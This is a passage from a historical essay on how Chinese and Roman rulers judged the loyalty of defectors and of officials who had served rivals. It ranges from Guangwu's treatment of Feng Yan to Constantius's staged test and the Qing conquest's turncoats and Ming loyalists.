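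The ending changes more. In the *Zhanguo ce* the seducer is still choosing when his friend questions him. In Feng Yan's version he has already married the elder wife when someone asks, "Isn't she the one who cursed you?" He replies that when she was another man's wife he wanted her to respond to him, and now that she is his he wants her to curse other men. In Chinese, his reply is two matching six-character phrases. It is neater than the answer in the *Zhanguo ce* but omits the words "for me", so the cursing sounds less like a service to the husband.

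Feng Yan's situation fits the story better than Chen Zhen's did. Chen Zhen had to imagine how the king of Chu would treat a traitor, whereas Guangwu had actually made Feng Yan an overture and been refused, and the lord Feng Yan was protecting had since died. By the previous section's reasoning, the refusal was also good evidence of loyalty, because Guangwu was clearly winning and a man thinking only of his prospects would have gone over to him with Tian Yi.

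But Feng Yan told the story to a friend, whereas Chen Zhen had told it to the king who was judging him. Feng Yan also drew a moral for ministers rather than emperors. He said that Heaven's will is hard to know but the right way for men is easy to keep, and that a minister who keeps to it need not fear death. Fan Ye wrote more than four centuries after this private conversation, so the exact words may be his or an earlier writer's.

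### Why Guangwu passed him over

Guangwu forgave much worse offences. The *Hou Han shu* extracts describe how, after taking the city of Handan from a rival, he found thousands of letters that his own officials and others had exchanged with the enemy. He burned them unread in front of his generals so that those who had wavered would stop worrying. When he besieged Luoyang in 25 CE, its defender Zhu Wei was afraid to surrender because he had helped plot the killing of Guangwu's elder brother. Guangwu sent word that a man with great things to do does not dwell on small grudges. Zhu Wei surrendered the city while the Gengshi emperor, whom he served, was still alive, and Guangwu made him a general and a marquis.

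Guangwu also accepted men who had first resisted him. According to the Chinese Text Project's *Feng Cen Jia Lie Zhuan*, the local official Feng Yi defended the town of Fucheng against Guangwu on Wang Mang's behalf. Guangwu's men captured him outside the walls, and he won his release by offering to bring five towns over to Guangwu's side. He then held Fucheng against about a dozen other commanders and opened the gates when Guangwu returned. He became Guangwu's chief clerk and later one of his leading generals.

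Zhu Wei had a city to surrender to Guangwu and Feng Yi had five towns, but Feng Yan and Bao Yong had sent their army home before they came to him. When Guangwu asked where it was, Bao Yong said that he would have been ashamed to use his dead lord's soldiers to win favour. The emperor praised the answer but did not like it. The scruple that made the two men worth employing had also left them with nothing to offer, until the siege of Huai gave Bao Yong a second chance. The *Hou Han shu* says that he redeemed his offence by this service. In other words, Guangwu treated Bao Yong's loyalty to the Gengshi emperor as an offence and employed him because he had made up for it.

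Guangwu had some reason to be cautious. Su (2012), in *Traveling and Expression during Eras of Change*, recounts that Feng Yan had earlier served on the staff of one of Wang Mang's generals and had urged the general to turn against Wang Mang and keep his army until the outcome was clearer. The general refused and died fighting. Feng Yan was therefore not loyal to everyone he served, though he might have answered that a usurper deserved no loyalty. Su also points out that Guangwu had once supported the Gengshi emperor and then changed sides. Guangwu may have been uncomfortable around someone who had stayed with Gengshi.

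Guangwu did not change his mind about Feng Yan. He eventually made him magistrate of Quyang county, where Feng Yan killed a notorious bandit and accepted the surrender of 5,000 others, but received no reward. In 30 CE, after an eclipse, Feng Yan submitted eight proposals for better government, and Guangwu was about to receive him. An official whom Feng Yan had once punished then told two men in charge of the emperor's secretariat that Feng Yan meant to attack them, and they blocked the audience. Feng Yan later befriended the empress's brothers, and lost his position when the emperor moved against his in-laws' hangers-on.

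Fan Ye thought that Feng Yan's comparison was right. He wrote that every man choosing a wife knows to take the woman who cursed him, but that rulers cannot do the same when choosing officials. His explanation is terse, but he seems to mean that a man can reverse his jealousy more easily than he can forgive someone for doing right at his expense. He concluded that Guangwu had succeeded with Bao Yong and failed with Feng Yan.

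This is a little generous about Bao Yong, but it identifies a real difference between the seducer and an emperor. When the elder wife refused him, the seducer lost one affair and still had another with the younger wife. Feng Yan's refusal kept territory and troops from Guangwu while he was fighting for his throne. Someone harmed that much by a man's loyalty to a rival would have to be unusually detached to see it as a recommendation.

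It helped a man who had served a rival to have someone at court argue his case. Xiahou Ying did this for Ji Bu while Liu Bang was still angry. Bao Yong needed similar help years later, when he stopped on an official journey to bow and weep at the Gengshi emperor's tomb. Guangwu was displeased and asked his ministers what they thought of an imperial envoy behaving this way. One of them, Zhang Zhan, replied that a loyal man does not forget his lord, and the emperor let the matter drop. In Feng Yan's case, the officials Guangwu listened to were Feng's enemies.

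Feng Yan finally tried a different argument in old age, probably around 55 CE, when he wrote a long poem about his disappointments. In its preface he says that a man should change with the times, now a dragon and now a snake, and asks why he should keep to a single rule of conduct. Su takes this as a message to Guangwu that circumstances had dictated Feng's choices, and remarks that it would have suited the persuaders of the Warring States, who owed loyalty to no single ruler, better than the subject of a unified empire. Neither Guangwu nor the next emperor employed Feng, who died poor.

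## A staged test, a slandering defector and the turncoats of the Qing conquest

Liu Bang and Guangwu learned who was loyal because war put real temptations in front of other men's officers. A ruler at peace sees fewer such temptations and may stage one. Eusebius describes a Roman emperor who did so in *Life of Constantine*. Eusebius, a bishop in Palestine who knew Constantine, the first Christian emperor, wrote the book after Constantine died in 337 CE. Averil Cameron and Stuart Hall published an English translation in 1999.

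### Constantius tempts his own servants

The emperor in the story is Constantine's father, Constantius, one of four men who ruled the Roman Empire together when the persecution of Christians began in 303. The purge started in the imperial palaces. According to Eusebius, Constantius told everyone in his service, from domestic servants to governors, that those who sacrificed to the gods could stay and expect the usual promotions, while those who refused would lose their posts and all access to him. After they had chosen, he revealed that it was a trick. He condemned the men who had sacrificed as cowardly and selfish, and asked how they could keep faith with an emperor if they had no conscience about God. He banished them from the palace and made those who had refused his bodyguards and closest friends.

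The seducer in Chen Zhen's story wanted both women to accept him and learned about their loyalty by accident, whereas Constantius made his offer only to learn who was loyal. He could make everyone the same offer at the same time, so differences in the offer did not explain the different answers. He threatened those who refused only with the loss of their careers, while Christians elsewhere were dying for the same refusal. The test therefore showed him who would give up a career for a conviction, but not who would hold out under torture.

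The test could show this only about Christians, because a man who worshipped the old gods betrayed nobody by sacrificing to them. Yet Eusebius writes that Constantius gave the choice to all his servants, and he calls those who complied traitors to God. Either Eusebius was thinking only of the Christians, or Constantius dismissed pagans for practising their own religion.

Even a Christian who sacrificed had a fair defence. An invitation to disloyalty normally comes from an outsider, but this one came from the emperor himself. The man could say that he had put the emperor's order above everything, including his own soul, and that an emperor should want this in a bodyguard. The men who refused had shown that they would obey God before Constantius. Constantius could overlook this as long as he never asked them to do anything their religion forbade. His fellow emperors saw such refusals as disobedience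 and punished them.

The trick also depended on surprise. Constantius's servants had good reason to believe him, because his colleagues were making the same demand in earnest. If they had guessed what he was doing, the ambitious would have refused as promptly as the devout, and he would have learned almost nothing. A ruler has the same problem when his ministers refuse offers because they know he admires refusal. Constantius might even have banished a frightened but otherwise honest man and kept a quick-witted opportunist to guard his bedroom. He also could not easily repeat the test, because the next time he gave a repugnant order, his servants would wonder whether he wanted them to obey it.

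A ruler's reputation for staging tests is useful in one way, because a minister who cannot tell a staged offer from a real one is wise to refuse every offer. This stops working once an enemy can prove that his offer is genuine, for example by arriving with an army.

We have good reasons to doubt that Constantius did any of this. Eusebius gives no names, place or date, and he announces early in the book that he will choose the most significant events and offer "unrestrained praises". Just before the test he tells a similar story, in which the senior emperor sends envoys to rebuke Constantius for his empty treasury. Constantius asks the rich men of his provinces to show their loyalty with money, and they fill the treasury. He shows it to the envoys and then gives the money back. In both stories Constantius makes a demand, watches how people respond and then cancels it, though the loyal subjects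 comply with the first demand and refuse the second.

Smith (1997), in *The Religion of Constantius I*, sees no reason to think that Eusebius had any source on Constantius's religion other than Constantine. Constantine claimed the throne as his father's son, and after his conversion he presented his father as a pious ruler who had resisted the persecution. Lactantius, another Christian writer who knew Constantine, reports that Constantius destroyed churches, but Eusebius denies it. A group of bishops wrote in a letter that Constantius did not persecute Christians, and Smith accepts that he persecuted them little or not at all after becoming a senior emperor. But Smith finds no good evidence that Constantius worshipped only one god. In 310 an orator told Constantine that Jupiter himself had welcomed his father to heaven.

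A worshipper of Jupiter could still have admired men who refused to change gods to keep a salary, so Smith's argument does not rule the story out. But it makes the speech about God that Eusebius gives him hard to believe.

### The wife who abused her last husband

Constantius saw his servants choose, but a ruler who receives a defector from abroad has usually seen nothing of the man's past service, and may have to judge him by how he talks about it. Chen Zhen advises a king about this in the *Yulizi*, a book of parables by the scholar Liu Ji. In the annotated Japanese translation *劉基『郁離子』訳註（一）*, Li Lei (2026) dates the book to about 1357, near the end of the Mongol Yuan dynasty. Li points out that Liu Ji took historical figures from earlier writers and reworked them. The Chen Zhen of the *Yulizi* is therefore a literary character, written some 1,600 years after the historical adviser lived.

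In *郤惡奔秦*, the Chinese text of the parable on the Chinese Text Project, Qin and Chu have fallen out, and a senior Chu minister named Xi E flees to Qin. He denounces Chu so thoroughly that the king of Qin is delighted and wants to give him a noble rank. Chen Zhen then tells the king about a divorced woman in his neighbourhood. She remarried and told her new husband every day about the old one's faults, and they got on very well. Then she lost his affection too, married a lodger south of the city wall, and criticised her second husband as she had her first. The lodger repeated this to the second husband, who laughed and said that she used to tell him the same things. Chen Zhen warns that if Xi E ever offends the king and moves on, he will say about the king what he now says about Chu. The king does not employ Xi E.

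In both of Chen Zhen's parables, a woman insults someone. The wife worth having, in the first, curses a stranger on her husband's behalf, while the wife to avoid, in the second, abuses her old husband to please a new one.

But the abuse is evidence of a milder fault than that of the younger wife, who betrayed her husband while he was relying on her. The divorced woman may have been faithful to each husband for as long as he kept her, since nothing in the story suggests otherwise. Chen Zhen predicts only how Xi E will talk after a quarrel with the king. Such talk could still do harm, because a former minister can tell an enemy a good deal about a court just by complaining about it accurately, but it is less serious than selling secrets while in office.

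It is also weaker evidence. Almost any defector has a reason to speak ill of the ruler he has left, because his host enjoys hearing it and silence might look like lingering attachment. If most defectors do this, we can learn little about Xi E in particular from his abuse. We learn more from a man who declines to join in, such as Bao Yong, who wept at the Gengshi emperor's tomb. The complaints may also be true, and a man who makes them may serve his new ruler loyally, as Han Xin did.

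The second husband can laugh because he has heard the speech before. The king of Qin has heard Xi E denounce only one country, so Chen Zhen has to imagine a second denunciation. A patient king could have checked whether Xi E's charges against Chu were true, or asked in Chu how he had spoken of people there.

Abuse does have one advantage as evidence, in that people can easily pass it on. The lodger merely repeats his wife's words to her former husband, whereas the seducer could hardly tell anyone what he knew about the younger wife.

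By this test, the Chen Zhen of the *Zhanguo ce* does well, because he praised the king of Chu even while defending himself in Qin. Liu Ji's own record is more complicated, because he had been a Yuan official and, about three years after writing the *Yulizi*, joined the rebel leader who later overthrew the dynasty and founded the Ming.

### The Qing conquest

In April 1644 the Ming dynasty lost Beijing to another rebel, Li Zicheng. According to the 17th-century historian Ji Liuqi, cited in *The Early-Qing Discourse on Loyalty* (Chan, 2000), about 4,000 of the scholar-officials in the city surrendered and 20 killed themselves. The Manchus, from the northeast, defeated Li Zicheng that year and established their Qing dynasty in Beijing. They took nearly two more decades to conquer the south, where Ming princes set up successive rival courts. Most of the Chinese elite accepted the new rulers.

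The Manchus encouraged Ming officials to change sides, rewarded those who did, and described the change as obedience to Heaven's will. In 1644 they also praised the officials who had died for the Ming when Li Zicheng took Beijing that year. This did not conflict with encouraging defection, because Li was the Manchus' enemy too. Officials who later died resisting the Manchus received no official recognition for more than a century.

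The philosopher Liu Zongzhou was one of them. He starved himself to death in 1645, after Qing troops had taken Nanjing, the seat of the first southern court. Qian Qianyi, a famous scholar and Ming official, surrendered in Nanjing and served the Qing in Beijing in 1646 and 1647. He then resigned and went home, and in 1648 the authorities imprisoned him on suspicion of helping the resistance. They released him for lack of evidence, but the modern historian Chen Yinke concluded that he had been involved. Qian may have been pliable and let down one master after another, or he may have been loyal to the Ming at heart and surrendered in a moment of weakness. In either case, the Qing gained little from winning him over.

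Another defector did the Qing much more harm. The Ming general Wu Sangui had let the Manchus through the Great Wall in 1644 and fought for them afterwards. In 1673 he rebelled, and two other powerful lords in the south joined him. Now it was Qing officials who had to refuse invitations to change sides. Fan Chengmo and Ma Xiongzhen died for refusing, and the Kangxi emperor honoured them. Chan dates the emperor's promotion of the strict Neo-Confucian teaching that a minister owes his ruler absolute loyalty to 1669, so the rebellion did not cause this policy, but it gave him a practical reason to continue it.

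Scholars who wanted the Qing to honour men who had died fighting it had to argue more carefully than if the men had died for it. In 1655 Tang Bin told the emperor that the Ming loyalists differed from ordinary rebels because, as Ming subjects, they had had a duty to defend their dynasty. Xu Qianxue, who helped direct the official history of the Ming, later wrote that each man has his own allegiance, much as Zhu Jia had argued on behalf of Ji Bu. The historian Wan Sitong saw no contradiction in praising such men for their loyalty while executing them for their resistance. In the parable, the seducer valued the elder wife's refusal only after her husband had died, but Wan thought a ruler could admire an enemy's loyalty while it was still harming him.

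The Qianlong emperor (r. 1736–1795) finally gave the loyalists official recognition. In 1776 his officials completed a register of those who had died for the Ming, and he gave Liu Zongzhou a posthumous title. Chan estimates from this register and a modern index of loyalists that about 3,700 people died for the Ming and about 2,000 survivors withdrew from public life. In 1777 Qianlong ordered his historians to compile the *Biographies of Twice-Serving Ministers*, which condemned Ming officials who had gone over to the Qing, including Qian Qianyi.

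The Qing wanted other rulers' officials to defect and its own to stay loyal, much as the seducer wanted other men's wives to give in and his own to refuse. But the seducer had to live with the wife he chose, whereas the officials Qianlong was judging were long dead by 1777. He could neither employ Liu Zongzhou nor dismiss Qian Qianyi, so he gave up nothing by praising one and shaming the other. He was really addressing his own officials, as Liu Bang had done by beheading Lord Ding, though Qianlong needed only two books to do it.

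Qianlong was also disowning people who had helped put his family on the throne. Some Ming officials might have held out in 1645 if they had known how the conquerors' descendants would write about them, since educated men of the time cared a great deal about their reputations after death. The next invader of China would have to recruit officials who had read Qianlong's lists and might refuse for the same reason.

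The turncoats' contemporaries were often kinder to them than later generations, who condemned them all but no longer had to choose whether to submit to the Qing. Chan finds that Qian Qianyi kept the friendship of leading loyalists, and that people honoured Qiu Junsun, a Ming magistrate who negotiated with Qing troops and saved the people of his county from a massacre.

Qianlong's historians also had trouble deciding who had served two dynasties. Chan (2013), in *On the Selection Criteria of the Qianlong Biographies of Twice-Serving Ministers*, explains that an edict of 1791 removed from the list men who had held only a Ming degree or a trainee position. This was reasonable, because a man who had passed an examination but never held office hardly had a master to betray. Yet Liang Qingbiao and two others whom the new definition did not cover stayed on the list. Chan blames the emperor's prejudice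 and misjudgement, and historians who went along with him.

### Serving a second master

The idea that serving a second ruler is shameful goes back to a maxim in chapter 82 of the *Shiji* (Chinese Text Project, *Biographies of Tian Dan*). In 284 BCE, Yan overran Qi. The Yan commander heard that a worthy man, Wang Zhu, lived in the town of Huayi, so he kept his troops thirty *li* from the town. He offered Wang Zhu a general's post and the income from ten thousand households, and when Wang Zhu declined, he threatened to slaughter the town. Wang Zhu answered that a loyal minister does not serve two rulers and a chaste woman does not take a second husband, and then hanged himself from a tree.

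If Wang Zhu was right about loyalty, the agents most worth recruiting will refuse. The qualities that made the Yan commander want him also made him turn the offer down. By the same rule, the elder wife should reject the seducer again when he proposes, and if she accepts, she is not the perfectly loyal woman he took her for. Some later moralists meant the rule literally. Shimomi's (下見) *藍鼎元『女学』の研究〔II〕* translates and discusses a textbook for women by the 18th-century official Lan Dingyuan. Lan quotes Wang Zhu right after a passage from the *Book of Rites* saying that a wife stays bound to her husband all her life, and so does not remarry when he dies.

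But the seducer needs only a wife who will be faithful while he is alive. Whether she remarries after his death does not affect his safety. Bao Yong and Feng Yan understood their duty in this narrower way and went over to Guangwu once their lord was dead. A ruler who wants reliable ministers can accept such men without lowering his standards.

Even Wang Zhu's admirers did not apply his words strictly. In Sima Qian's account, the officials of Qi who had fled felt ashamed when they heard about his death, because he had held no office and they had. They gathered in the city of Ju, found the late king's son and put him on the throne. This meant serving a second ruler, yet Sima Qian tells it as an act of loyalty. Their loyalty was to the royal house or the state of Qi, so it passed to the new king.

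Huang Zongxi, a pupil of Liu Zongzhou who had taken part in the resistance to the Qing, allowed loyalty to pass much further than from a father to his son. In *Waiting for the Dawn*, a book on government from the 1660s, he argued that the world is too big for one man to govern, so the ruler has to share the work with ministers. A minister therefore takes office "for all-under-Heaven, not for the prince", and should refuse orders that go against the right way of governing. Someone who follows a ruler to his death merely because the ruler is dying behaves like a personal favourite. On this view, a minister who moves from a fallen ruler to a new one who governs well has not changed masters, because he still works for the same people.

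But any turncoat can say this. When the commander Zhao Zhilong and his colleagues surrendered Nanjing in 1645, they said they were saving millions of lives, which may even have been true. A new ruler can learn more from what such men do when their duty and their interests diverge. Wang Zhonghui saved his county in Shandong from war and, according to Huang, retired from office after 1644. Because he took no reward, we can more easily believe that he acted for the people of the county. But because he retired, the Qing could not make use of him.

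Huang did not use his own argument to justify taking office either. He and his friend Gu Yanwu came to accept Qing rule in their later years, but both kept calling themselves Ming subjects. The 18th-century historian Quan Zuwang still reproached Huang for his book's title, because one could read it as "waiting for the visit of a new ruler". Quan defined a loyalist as someone who would not serve two dynasties, but he applied this only to people who had served the first one. He saw nothing wrong with a Chinese scholar serving the Mongols if the scholar had never been a subject of the dynasty they overthrew.

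This left the Qing two ways to benefit from loyalists who would not serve it. It could offer them work they could regard as a duty to the old dynasty. Wan Sitong refused every official position but worked on the government's history of the Ming from 1679 to 1702. The Qing could also wait a generation, because most of the surviving loyalists did not object when their descendants sat the Qing examinations and took office. Gu Yanwu never served the Qing, but three of his nephews did, among them Xu Qianxue, who argued for honouring the Ming dead.
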